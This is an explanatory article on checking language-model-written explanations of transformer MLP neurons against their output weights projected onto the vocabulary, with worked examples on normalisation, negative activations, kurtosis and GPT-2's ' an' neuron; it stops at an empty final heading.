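# Checking explanations of transformer neurons against their output weights

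## What a neuron explanation claims and what output weights can test

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its layers contain many thousands of small units called neurons. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside such networks, and they try to work out what each neuron contributes. Since 2023, they have used other language models for much of this work. These models write a short description of a neuron, such as "days of the week", from examples of text on which it responds strongly.

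Examples of that kind show what a neuron responds to in the text, but not how it changes the model's prediction. The model's weights provide evidence about that change. Whenever a neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector to the model's running state, and multiplying that vector by a single matrix gives a list of tokens whose scores the neuron raises or lowers. Comparing this list with the description is an easy check, provided it is clear whether the description is meant to cover what the neuron responds to, how it changes the prediction, or both.

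### Inside one neuron

A transformer keeps one vector for each token position and passes it from layer to layer. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool for inspecting and editing models, describes the now common view of this vector as a shared pathway that each module reads from and adds its output to. Researchers call this pathway the residual stream. Attention layers move information between positions. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which many papers call feed-forward layers, work on each position separately. The neurons discussed here are the hidden units of the MLP layers.

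Each neuron has a vector of input weights, *k*, with one entry per dimension of the residual stream. The layer takes the dot product of *k* with the current residual stream vector *x* and puts the result through a non-linear function *f*, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and squashes negative ones to roughly zero. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. It multiplies a second vector, the output weights *v*, and the layer adds the product to the residual stream. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the whole layer as a sum over its neurons. Without the constant bias terms, the sum is

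$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i .$$

An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Only a neuron's activation depends on the text. Its output weights are fixed after training, so an analyst can study them without running the model.

Many newer models use a gated variant with two input vectors per neuron. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, give the activation as

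$$\mathrm{SiLU}(w^1 \cdot x)\,(w^2 \cdot x),$$

where SiLU is a smooth function that behaves much like *f* above. The second factor can take either sign, so a gated neuron can have a strongly negative activation as well as a strongly positive one. When the activation is negative, the neuron adds its output weights with the sign reversed, and the tokens it would otherwise promote lose score. Choi and colleagues therefore collect two sets of texts for every neuron and describe each separately. One of their neurons has its most negative activations on passages about Portland, Puget Sound and Kent in Washington State, and its most positive ones on passages that mention the eastern Sierra and the east coast. A description of such a neuron is incomplete until it names the sign it refers to.

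After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream vector and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix that produces one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A neuron can influence the logits in two ways. It has a direct effect if the vector it added is still present in the residual stream at the end and shifts the logits. It has an indirect effect if later layers take the altered residual stream as input and compute something different. Multiplying the neuron's output weights by the unembedding gives its vocabulary projection, a list of token scores that describes only the direct effect. The tokens at the top of the list are the promoted tokens and those at the bottom are the suppressed tokens, assuming a positive activation.

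### Writing and scoring an explanation

The automated method comes from OpenAI, where Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied it to GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 neurons in all. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the procedure in detail. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through the model and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For a given neuron they took the five excerpts containing the highest activations and pasted them into a prompt for GPT-4, with each token next to its activation. GPT-4 then wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. (Accounts of the numbers differ: Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of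 course notes, give 50,000 texts and the top 20.)

To score a description, OpenAI gives it to a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, along with excerpts that were not used to write it. The simulator predicts how active the neuron will be on each token without seeing the real activations. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, so a perfect match scores 1 and a description that doesn't help scores around 0. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons with explanations scoring at least 0.8, but acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. Choi and colleagues cite an average of 0.151.

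Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, kept the scheme and improved its parts. Their explainer model receives between 10 and 20 excerpts with the highly activating tokens marked in the text, which scored better in their tests than OpenAI's columns of tokens and numbers. It writes 25 candidate descriptions per neuron, and a simulator trained for the task scores each candidate on 20 strongly activating excerpts and five random ones that the explainer was not given. The best candidate goes into the database. Scores for the same neuron can vary widely. One neuron in the last layer responds to spelling, and a description listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86, while a plausible description based on meaning, "mentions of stability, reliability" and similar ideas, scored 0.08.

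In this way the team described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about five cents each. On a sample of 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for a human expert who could revise against the same simulator. Neither score can be compared with OpenAI's 0.151. When Choi and colleagues rescored the same descriptions using an ordinary prompted model as the simulator, the averages fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's, so a good part of any score depends on the simulator.

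The score is lenient even as a test of what activates a neuron. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took 300 of the GPT-2 XL explanations that scored 0.8 or more (about 1,700 by their count) and built test sentences for each. The neurons activated on only 64% of the strings that fitted their explanations, and only half of the strings that activated them fitted the explanations. Among these explanations, the OpenAI score had a slightly negative correlation with the test results (−0.1).

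Huang and colleagues trace the leniency to the choice of excerpts. OpenAI computed the score on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and the explanation reads "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001", which is very unlikely in a large body of text. A score of 0.8 is therefore decent evidence about the neuron's strongest activations but rather weak evidence about the rest.

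### Two claims behind one description

If a neuron's explanation is "business and competition," it could mean that text about business activates the neuron (an input explanation) or that the neuron makes the model more likely to produce words about business (an output explanation). The simulation score tests only the input explanation, because it compares the neuron's activations with predicted activations without using its output weights. Replacing those weights with random numbers wouldn't change the neuron's activations on any given text, since its output reaches only later layers, so the explanation would keep the same score.

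OpenAI stated this limit when it released the work. Its example is a neuron that activates on full stops, which might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter or might add one to a count of sentences. If the neuron directly raises the probability of capitalised words, they should be among the tokens its output weights promote, whereas a sentence counter would act through later layers and its projection might have no recognisable theme.

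Bills and colleagues also had a more compute-intensive score, which Atkinson and Feucht describe as the paper's gold standard. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the model runs and measures how much the model's predictions change. Although it measures changes in output, this score is a weighted version of the same input test. Errors in the simulated activations count for more when they change the predictions more, and a description that predicts the activations perfectly gets a perfect score regardless of which tokens the neuron promotes.

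Huang and colleagues similarly distinguish information that a neuron encodes from information that the model uses. When they intervened on the GPT-2 XL neurons, they found little or no causal role for the concepts in the explanations. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "features" for both single neurons and SAE features, which are directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split a model's activations into many rarely active parts. One feature in the paper activates mainly on sentences about business and finance but promotes the concept of war. Someone writing an explanation from the activating text alone would have had no reason to mention war. The two concepts fit together because the feature contributes to phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

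An explanation that describes only the text that activates a neuron may be entirely correct even if the promoted tokens are unrelated to it, but those tokens show that it is partial. If the explanation describes what the neuron makes the model produce, unrelated tokens are evidence against it, at least for the neuron's direct effect. Promoted tokens that fit the explanation support the claim about output, but the claim about input still depends on the activation data.

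It therefore matters how an explanation was produced. Those from OpenAI and Transluce are input explanations, even if their wording suggests otherwise. Some newer explanations mix input and output evidence. For example, Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of neurons and features, lists a version of OpenAI's explainer, modified in May 2025, that also shows the explainer model the top positive logits. Checking such an explanation against promoted tokens is partly circular, because the explainer has already seen those tokens.

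OpenAI published the data needed for this check alongside its neuron explanations. The description of its code repository, as reproduced by the index Ecosyste.ms, lists a dataset of the tokens with the most positive and most negative output weights for each GPT-2 XL neuron. According to a later correction in the same description, OpenAI had run its GPT-2 models with a slightly wrong version of the activation function, which shifted the recorded activations by a median of 0.009 in the smallest model. The error does not affect the token lists, since these come from the weights.

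### Where the reading of weights as tokens comes from

Applying the unembedding before the end of the network goes back to the "logit lens", which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed in 2020. Any residual stream vector has the right shape for the unembedding, so one can multiply a vector from a middle layer by the unembedding matrix and read off the tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. However, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions on models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

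Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, applied the same multiplication to the output weights of single neurons. In a 16-layer model, they compared the token each neuron promoted most with the word that came next in the text that activated the neuron most. The two almost never agreed in the first ten layers. From the eleventh layer on, agreement rose to 3.5%, which is low but thousands of times the chance rate. They suggest that lower layers may represent tokens differently from the unembedding.

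Two years later, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, no longer expected each neuron to promote one particular next word. They treated each neuron's contribution as an update that promotes a concept, with a fixed part (the projected output weights) and a part that varies with the text (the activation). One GPT-2 neuron promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and "sushi". Graduate students looked for common themes among the 30 most promoted tokens of sampled GPT-2 neurons and could assign 37% of the tokens to a concept, against 16% for random vectors. The projections therefore carry information, although people also found themes in the random vectors.

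### The order of the check

That last finding is a reason to take the steps in order. The analyst first computes the vocabulary projection and lists the promoted and suppressed tokens, then decides whether the list is informative, because a score for how well an explanation matches a meaningless list is useless. If the list is informative, the analyst scores how well it fits the explanation. If the fit is poor, the explanation may cover only the input side, it may describe the opposite sign of activation, the neuron may work mainly through later layers, or the explanation may be wrong. To find out which, the analyst sets the neuron's activation to chosen values and observes what the model generates, a technique called steering. The analyst rewrites the explanation last, once there is evidence for both what activates the neuron and what the neuron does to the output.

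## Computing the tokens a neuron promotes

The vocabulary projection follows from the last few operations a transformer performs. If a neuron has output weights $w$ (the $v_i$ of the earlier formula) and activation $a$ at some token position, it adds the vector $aw$ to the residual stream there. Later layers only add more vectors, so $aw$ is still one term of the final sum $r$, even if another term cancels it.

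The model then normalises $r$. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides $r$ by the root mean square of its coordinates, $s$, and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned weight. These weights together form the gain, $g$. If $U$ is the unembedding, with one row per token, and $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, the logits are

$$U\left(\frac{g \odot r}{s}\right).$$

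As long as $s$ stays fixed, this expression is linear in $r$. Each term of the sum contributes to the logits on its own, and the neuron's share is

$$\frac{a}{s}\,U(g \odot w).$$

This is the neuron's direct effect. Fixing $s$ is an approximation, because $s$ depends on $r$ and therefore slightly on the neuron, and it misses neurons that work mainly by changing $s$. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for disabled layers, fixes $s$ at the value it had when the model processed the text, and reports that the result corresponds to the direct effect as defined in causal inference. The study did this for whole attention and MLP layers. The same algebra holds for one neuron, because an MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons.

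The factor $a/s$ is the same for every token, so an analyst who only wants to know which tokens rank first and last can drop it and compute $U(g \odot w)$, which requires no text.

OpenAI's token lists for GPT-2 XL come from a formula of this kind. The repository's description, as Ecosyste.ms reproduces it, defines the output weight between neuron `n` of layer `l` and token `t` as

`h{l}.mlp.c_proj.w[:, n, :] @ diag(ln_f.g) @ wte[t, :]`

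Here `@` is matrix multiplication. The first factor is the neuron's output weights, the second is the gain of the final normalisation, and the third is the token's row in the embedding matrix, which GPT-2 reuses as its unembedding. The same description also defines an input weight, which multiplies the token's row by the gain of the normalisation before the MLP layer and by the neuron's input weights, and indicates which tokens' embeddings would activate the neuron. The published files contain both kinds of list, but only the output list is relevant to which tokens the neuron promotes.

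### A worked example

Take a model with RMSNorm, a residual stream of three dimensions and a vocabulary of five tokens. A neuron has output weights $w = (0.5, 0.3, -0.2)$, and the gain is $g = (1, 2, 1)$. Multiplying them coordinate by coordinate gives $(0.5, 0.6, -0.2)$. A token's score is the dot product of this vector with the token's unembedding row, so " war" gets $2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.6 = 1.6$. (The space at the start belongs to the token.)

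| Token | Unembedding row | Score | Score without the gain | Change in logit at $a = 3$, $s = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " war" | (2, 1, 0) | 1.6 | 1.3 | +2.4 |
| " trade" | (0, 1, 1) | 0.4 | 0.1 | +0.6 |
| " the" | (0, 0, 0.5) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.15 |
| " bank" | (−1, 0, 1) | −0.7 | −0.7 | −1.05 |
| " cat" | (0, −1, 1) | −0.8 | −0.5 | −1.2 |

The neuron promotes " war" with or without the gain. Its most suppressed token is " cat", but an analyst who left out the gain would have reported " bank".

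The last column shows how the scores affect the prediction. At an activation of 3 and a norm scale of 2, the neuron raises the logit of " war" by 1.8 relative to that of " trade". The softmax exponentiates logits, so the odds of " war" over " trade" rise by a factor of $e^{1.8}$, or about 6. Doubling the activation squares that factor to about 37, while an activation of 0.3 gives a factor of only 1.2. A neuron's weak activations therefore have far less direct effect than its strong ones.

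A token with a positive score can still become less likely, because its probability also depends on how the neuron changes the logits of all the other tokens in the vocabulary. If all five tokens start at 20%, the neuron raises " war" to 77% and lowers " trade" to 13%, even though it increases the logit of " trade", because it increases the logit of " war" far more.

### Handling the normalisation

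Researchers usually include the gain by folding it into the unembedding, which means multiplying each column of $U$ by the matching entry of $g$. Multiplying the new matrix by $w$ then gives the right scores. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes folding as a standard preprocessing step, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) also folds the final normalisation's parameters into the unembedding. TransformerLens, a common interpretability library, can do this when it loads a model. An analyst needs to know whether it has, because applying the gain again to folded weights distorts the list, just as leaving it out does.

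Gemma-2, a model family from Google, stores each gain minus one. In the toy case the file would contain $(0, 1, 0)$ instead of $(1, 2, 1)$. Using the stored numbers as the gain would give 0.3 for both " war" and " trade", hiding the fact that the neuron favours one of them. For this reason, Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, switched off the library's preprocessing and handled the gain explicitly when reading emotion directions (not neurons) through the unembedding of Gemma-2 27B.

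In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) define the projection of a neuron's weights in Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 as the weights times the unembedding, without the gain. Omitting the gain is simpler and can leave the top of a list unchanged, as in the example, but it doesn't match the model's actual calculation.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who use the projection to generate descriptions, take another route. They pass the neuron's or SAE feature's vector through the final normalisation as if it were the whole residual stream, and then multiply by the unembedding:

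$$U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(w).$$

This includes the gain, but it divides $w$ by its own scale instead of the scale of $r$. For a single neuron with RMSNorm, the order of the tokens does not change. The scores in the example grow by a factor of about 2.8, to 4.5 for " war" and −2.2 for " cat". The scores no longer depend on the length of $w$, so a neuron with tiny output weights gets scores as large as a neuron with big weights.

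Normalising $w$ itself has a further problem with LayerNorm, the older normalisation used in GPT-2 and Pythia. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) defines LayerNorm as subtracting the mean of the coordinates, dividing by their standard deviation, multiplying by the gain and then adding a learned bias $b$. The model adds $b$ once, regardless of what any neuron does, so $b$ isn't part of a neuron's contribution to the logits. Normalising $w$ nevertheless adds $Ub$ to every neuron's scores, which shifts all the lists towards the same tokens. If the toy model's normalisation had a bias of $(0.5, 0, 0)$, " bank" would drop below " cat" even though the neuron was unchanged. Of the models Gur-Arieh and colleagues study, only GPT-2 small has such a bias, since Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 use RMSNorm.

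The calculation should also subtract the mean. In a LayerNorm model the neuron's share depends on $w$ minus the average of its coordinates, because the normalisation discards whatever is common to all of them. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) computes the projection this way, centring the output weights, multiplying by the gain and then applying the unembedding. OpenAI's formula includes the gain but not the centring. In the three-dimensional example the average is 0.2, large enough that " bank" would again become the most suppressed token. A real neuron has hundreds or thousands of output weights, whose average is probably much closer to zero, so the error in OpenAI's lists is likely to be small. Still, centring takes only one subtraction, so there is little reason to skip it.

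Some analysts project onto the embedding matrix instead of the unembedding. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two on 700 SAE features, measuring how often descriptions written from the resulting tokens correctly predicted what activates the feature. The unembedding did slightly better in all three models (41% against 37% in Gemma-2 2B, 14% against 12% in Llama-3.1 8B and 20% against 13% in GPT-2 small), but the confidence intervals overlapped. Gemma-2 and GPT-2 use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so their gaps can only come from how the weights were prepared or from chance. A better reason to use the unembedding is that the model computes its logits with it.

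### From scores to a list of tokens

The scores can be centred too, by subtracting their average over the vocabulary. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, so this average doesn't affect the prediction. *The Hydra Effect* and *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) both subtract it. In the toy case the average is 0.08, so " war" goes from 1.6 to 1.52. The order stays the same, so an analyst who reads only the two ends of the list can skip this step. It matters to anyone who treats zero as the boundary between promoted and suppressed tokens, because a neuron that raised every logit by 2 would have only positive scores but promote nothing.

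The scores above are dot products, which depend on the length of a token's unembedding row as well as its direction. Cosine similarity divides the length out. If the row for " trade" were five times as long, its score would be 2.0 and it would overtake " war", although its cosine with the neuron's scaled output weights would still be 0.35, against 0.89 for " war". The dot product is correct for the direct effect, because the model computes logits with dot products and a token with a long row does gain more. Cosine similarity instead identifies the token whose row is closest in direction to the neuron's scaled output weights.

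Row length can also be an artefact. Avrahamy and colleagues exclude "glitch tokens", which the model hardly saw in training and whose rows have extreme lengths, because they would otherwise attract the search for interpretable directions. A few such tokens near the top of a neuron's list reflect the vocabulary more than the neuron.

Raw scores rank tokens within one neuron, but they don't show which of two neurons affects a token more unless each score is multiplied by its neuron's typical activation. In a gated MLP, the activation is proportional to one of the neuron's two input vectors, so doubling that vector and halving $w$ halves the scores without changing the neuron's effect.

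McCormick (2025) compared the weights of feed-forward neurons with the vocabulary and found that the closest matches were often very common or very rare tokens. He removes these, along with word fragments, to reduce clutter. Centring the scores does not help, because it shifts all tokens equally. Oh and colleagues keep the tokens but record how frequent they are in the training text. They also recompute the projection after removing the one, four or eight directions that account for most of the unembedding, which shows whether a list depends on those directions. Some neurons exist to promote a frequent word, so it is safer to hide frequent tokens when reading the list, and keep the full scores, than to delete them.

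The list has no agreed length. Oh and colleagues take the 16 highest and 16 lowest tokens, Gur-Arieh and colleagues take the top and bottom 50, and Avrahamy and colleagues describe directions from the top 50. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so 50 tokens are about 0.1% of it. Three or four entries, mostly spelling variants, may be enough for a neuron that promotes a single word, and everything below them is noise. If a neuron promotes a broad topic, the topic may not be visible until dozens of tokens are listed. Printing the scores beside the tokens makes it easy to tell these cases apart, because the scores of a single-word neuron fall sharply after the first few entries.

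Both ends of the list matter and should be kept separate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that, for simplicity, they did not distinguish promoted concepts from suppressed ones. That may be adequate for labeling a neuron's topic, but a neuron that promotes "war" would get the same description as one that suppresses it. Suppression is common in some parts of a model. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, measured the cosine between each neuron's input and output weights in 12 models. In all of them, the median was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones, so late neurons tend to write against the direction they detect. Such a neuron can respond to a concept whose tokens are at the bottom of its list.

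### When the activation is negative

The list of promoted tokens assumes a positive activation. This is nearly always safe in an MLP without gating, because GPT-2's activation function, GELU, never goes below about −0.17, so every strong activation is positive. Neurons in the gated MLPs of Llama, Gemma and OLMo can also have strongly negative activations, which reverse the ranking of tokens. At $a = -3$, the example neuron lowers " war" by 2.4 and raises " cat" by 1.2 and " bank" by 1.05.

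Gerstner and Schütze write $w_{\text{gate}}$ for the input vector of a gated neuron whose dot product goes through SiLU, and $w_{\text{in}}$ for the other input vector. They point out that reversing the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and the output weights leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, because the two changes cancel, but reverses the order of its vocabulary projection. The order of the list is therefore an accident of training, and which end the neuron promotes depends on the sign of its activation. An analyst with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations, like those from Transluce, should compare the positive description with the top of the list and the negative one with the bottom. Pooling the strongest activations regardless of sign would match some of the texts with the wrong tokens.

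A negative activation can also arise when $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ is slightly below zero, because SiLU then returns a small negative number and the activation takes the opposite sign to $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$. These small values can affect a model's predictions. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) describes an experiment that reversed the sign of the activation function's negative outputs in 2% of the neurons in each layer, chosen with a statistic called Wasserstein distance. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.50 to 2277. Setting the positive outputs of the top 2% to zero raised perplexity less. The result concerns many neurons at once and includes their indirect effects, so it doesn't show that small negative values matter for the tokens any single neuron promotes. Still, it shows that an analyst should record the sign of the activation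 instead of inferring it from the gate.

### The " an" neuron

The best-known example of a neuron with a clear vocabulary projection is neuron 892 in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large. Miller and Neo found it while investigating how the model chooses between " a" and " an", which depends on a word it has not yet produced, and published an account in 2023. To get the model to predict " an", they used two sentences about climbing fruit trees. The first ends with "picked a pear", and the second, about an apple tree, stops after "picked". GPT-2 Large gives " an" a probability of 64% as the next token.

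They first applied the logit lens after each layer and tracked the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a". This difference jumped after the MLP of layer 31, the fifth layer from the end. They then used activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another. In the second run they replaced "apple" with "lemon", so that the model should prefer " a". Restoring the output of layer 31's MLP from the apple run recovered 49% of the original difference between the two logits. Restoring neuron 892 alone recovered 50%, so the rest of the layer made no net contribution on this prompt.

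The analysts could not tell from patching how the neuron did this. It might have lowered " a", or it might have written something that a later layer turned into " an". The output weights showed that the neuron's direct effect was to raise " an". Their dot product with " an" was far higher than with unrelated tokens such as " any" and " had", and higher than that of any other neuron in the model. The other outliers on the neuron's list were mostly variants of the same word, such as " An" and "an". If the analysts had filtered out frequent tokens, they would have removed " an" from the list.

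The texts that activate the neuron fit this reading. In the 20 strongest examples in Neuroscope, an online collection of activating texts, the neuron is most active on tokens that come just before " an". Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who commented on the hackathon entry, objected to the phrase "encoding for an" in its summary because it suggested that the neuron activates on the word, when it actually predicts it.

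Miller and Neo next ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model and grouped positions by the neuron's activation. The share of positions where " an" was the model's top prediction rose with the activation, though somewhat noisily, and at the highest activations " an" was always the top prediction. The model predicted " an" only 1,500 times in text where the word occurred 12,000 times, so the test covers a small and probably easy part of the cases in which " an" was the right answer.

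High alignment with a token does not always come with such a clean trend. The output weights of neuron 1921 in layer 28 aligned closely with " though", but its activation tracked predictions of " though" poorly. The weights were almost as well aligned with " however", and the comparison counted each prediction of " however" as a miss. Miller and Neo then searched for pairs in which neuron and token were each other's best match by a wide margin. The five best pairs all showed strong correlations, but because the search selected for exclusive pairs, this is weak evidence about ordinary neurons.

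Even for neuron 892, the correlation is limited evidence that the neuron causes the model to predict " an". Attention heads and less well-aligned neurons may promote " an" in the same contexts, and a later layer can cancel what the neuron adds. Miller and Neo also noticed that the neuron's input weights are themselves aligned with " an", and suspect that it partly boosts a prediction the model is already making. If so, its activation would track the prediction even if removing the neuron changed little. Only the patching experiment tests causation, and it covers a single pair of prompts.

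## Deciding whether the projection is informative

Any vector of the right length can be projected onto the vocabulary and sorted to give a top 50, even if the resulting list is meaningless. The list for the " an" neuron was worth reading because one word and its variants scored far above everything else. If the scores of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens came from a normal distribution, the 50 highest would still be roughly 3 to 4 standard deviations above the mean. A reader who wanted a theme might well find one among them, as the graduate students in the GPT-2 study did with random vectors. The scores of the whole vocabulary are better evidence than the top of the list because they show whether the top tokens are outliers or just the upper end of an ordinary spread.

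### The shape of the scores

Let $z_t$ be the score of token $t$, $V$ the number of tokens, $\mu$ the mean score and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Three statistics describe the shape of the distribution:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t (z_t-\mu)^2, \qquad \text{skew} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{z_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{z_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4 .$$

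Variance measures the overall spread of the scores. Skew is positive if the extreme scores are mostly high and negative if they are mostly low. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are. It raises each score's distance from the mean to the fourth power, so a few extreme scores can have a large effect. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Some papers, including the one by Avrahamy and colleagues, subtract 3 and report "excess" kurtosis, which is 0 for a normal distribution. Anyone comparing numbers across papers has to check which version each one uses.

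The table gives the statistics for some invented neurons, using GPT-2's vocabulary. Each neuron's remaining scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Scores | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 1.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 50 tokens at +10 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 10.7 |
| 50 tokens at −10 | 1.1 | −0.8 | 10.7 |
| Half the vocabulary centred on +2, half on −2 | 5.0 | 0 | 1.7 |
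| One token at +30 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 18.4 |

Fifty tokens, a thousandth of the vocabulary, barely change the variance but more than triple the kurtosis. A neuron that divides the vocabulary into two halves has a kurtosis below 3, so a search for high kurtosis alone would miss it. In the last row, a single extreme token gives a higher kurtosis than a group of 50 related ones, so high kurtosis doesn't necessarily indicate a related group.

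Doubling all the scores quadruples their variance but doesn't change their skew or kurtosis. To compare the variance of two neurons, the analyst should therefore use cosines between the output weights and the unembedding rows, which removes both lengths. Reversing the sign of the output weights reverses the sign of the skew and doesn't change the kurtosis. In a gated MLP the sign of the output weights is arbitrary, so the skew shows which end of the list contains the outlier tokens. The sign of the activation determines whether the neuron promotes or suppresses those tokens.

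### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

These shapes occur in real models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues studied neurons from GPT-2 Medium that activate on the same text in five copies of the model trained from different random starting points. They ran several hundred automated tests on the neurons' vocabulary projections to check whether simple properties of tokens, such as containing a digit, accounted for the scores. They found three recurring patterns in the projections.

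A prediction neuron raises the scores of a coherent set of tokens and leaves most others roughly unchanged, which gives high kurtosis and positive skew. One example raises the integers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron also has high kurtosis, but its skew is negative. One example lowers tokens that contain an opening bracket. A partition neuron shifts most of the vocabulary, raising one group of tokens and lowering the other, so its variance is high. One example raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

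Whether the projection is informative depends heavily on the neuron's depth in the network. Gurnee and colleagues computed the statistics for all neurons in the five GPT-2 Medium models. In nearly the same pattern across all five, prediction neurons became steadily more common from about the middle of the network, before a sudden shift towards suppression neurons at the very end. GPT-2's shared embedding and unembedding matrix might have produced this pattern artificially, so they repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found largely the same pattern.

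The bottom of the token list is often the informative end. The 50 most promoted tokens of a suppression neuron can be as arbitrary as those of a random vector, while its 50 most suppressed tokens are all years. The text that activates such a neuron can also mislead, because suppression neurons activated far more often when the next token belonged to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that these neurons activate when, for example, a year is plausible but uncertain, and that the model combines several imprecise neurons, some promoting and some suppressing the same tokens, into a better estimate.

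### Kurtosis as a sign of a coherent concept

High kurtosis shows that a few tokens stand out, but those tokens could still have nothing in common. To test whether high kurtosis goes with related tokens, Avrahamy and colleagues compared the kurtosis of "concept vectors" with that of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers. Concept vectors are neurons that Hong and colleagues identified in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B in 2025. The projection of each one is about a single concept, and disabling the neuron makes the model worse at producing knowledge about that concept. The median concept vector had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B.

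That is a clear separation, but the comparison started with neurons already known to have coherent projections and found that their kurtosis was high. An analyst instead starts with a neuron that has high kurtosis and an unknown meaning. Suppose that 1% of a layer's neurons were concept vectors and half of them were above the layer's 90th percentile. They would make up only 5% of the neurons above that line. The others could be coherent too, since nobody has catalogued every coherent neuron, but the experiment doesn't establish it. High kurtosis is a good reason to read a neuron's list, but the analyst still has to read it to judge whether the projection is coherent.

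Low kurtosis is also ambiguous. Half the concept vectors in Llama-2-7B were below the 90th percentile. A neuron may also promote several concepts at once, which makes its scores look more normally distributed. If its output weights are the sum of ten directions whose scores are unrelated and equally spread, the excess kurtosis of the sum is a tenth of the average for the ten. The scores of a neuron with ten sharply defined concepts can therefore look almost like noise. Avrahamy and colleagues use kurtosis to split such output weights into parts, a technique to use when rewriting the explanation.

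Their other evidence comes from the training of OLMo-2-7B, where the median excess kurtosis of output weights was close to zero before training, rose sharply early on and then levelled off. The highest values were around layers 15 to 20 and in the final layers. Training therefore produces the heavy tails, but it also shapes the unembedding at the same time, so this doesn't show that every heavy tail reflects something the neuron has learned.

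### The baseline and the glitch tokens

Kurtosis varies so much with depth that a fixed threshold, such as 10, might pass a large share of the neurons near the end of a model and almost none near the start. The baseline to use is other neurons in the same layer, as in the work of both Gurnee and colleagues and Avrahamy and colleagues. This comparison takes little compute, because one matrix multiplication projects a whole layer. It also accounts for anything the layer's neurons share, such as a general tilt towards frequent words, which would make each of them look unusual compared with a random vector.

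However, a percentile can't show whether any neuron in a layer has an informative projection, because a tenth of the neurons are always in the top tenth. Passing a few hundred random vectors through the same unembedding gives a useful second baseline, which shows how heavy the tails are when there is nothing to find. The kurtosis of this baseline may be more than 3, because the rows of a trained unembedding differ in length and are related to one another.

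Before computing either baseline, the analyst should remove the under-trained glitch tokens, as Avrahamy and colleagues do. These tokens have extremely long unembedding rows, which tend to put them at the top or bottom of many unrelated neurons' lists. The last row of the table above shows how one such token can affect the kurtosis.

The analyst can also recompute the kurtosis without the one or two most extreme tokens. If it drops sharply, the analyst should look at those tokens individually. A real word such as " an" that dominates the lists of only a few neurons is a finding, while an odd string that appears in hundreds of lists is an artefact of the vocabulary.

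### Neurons that act through the final normalisation

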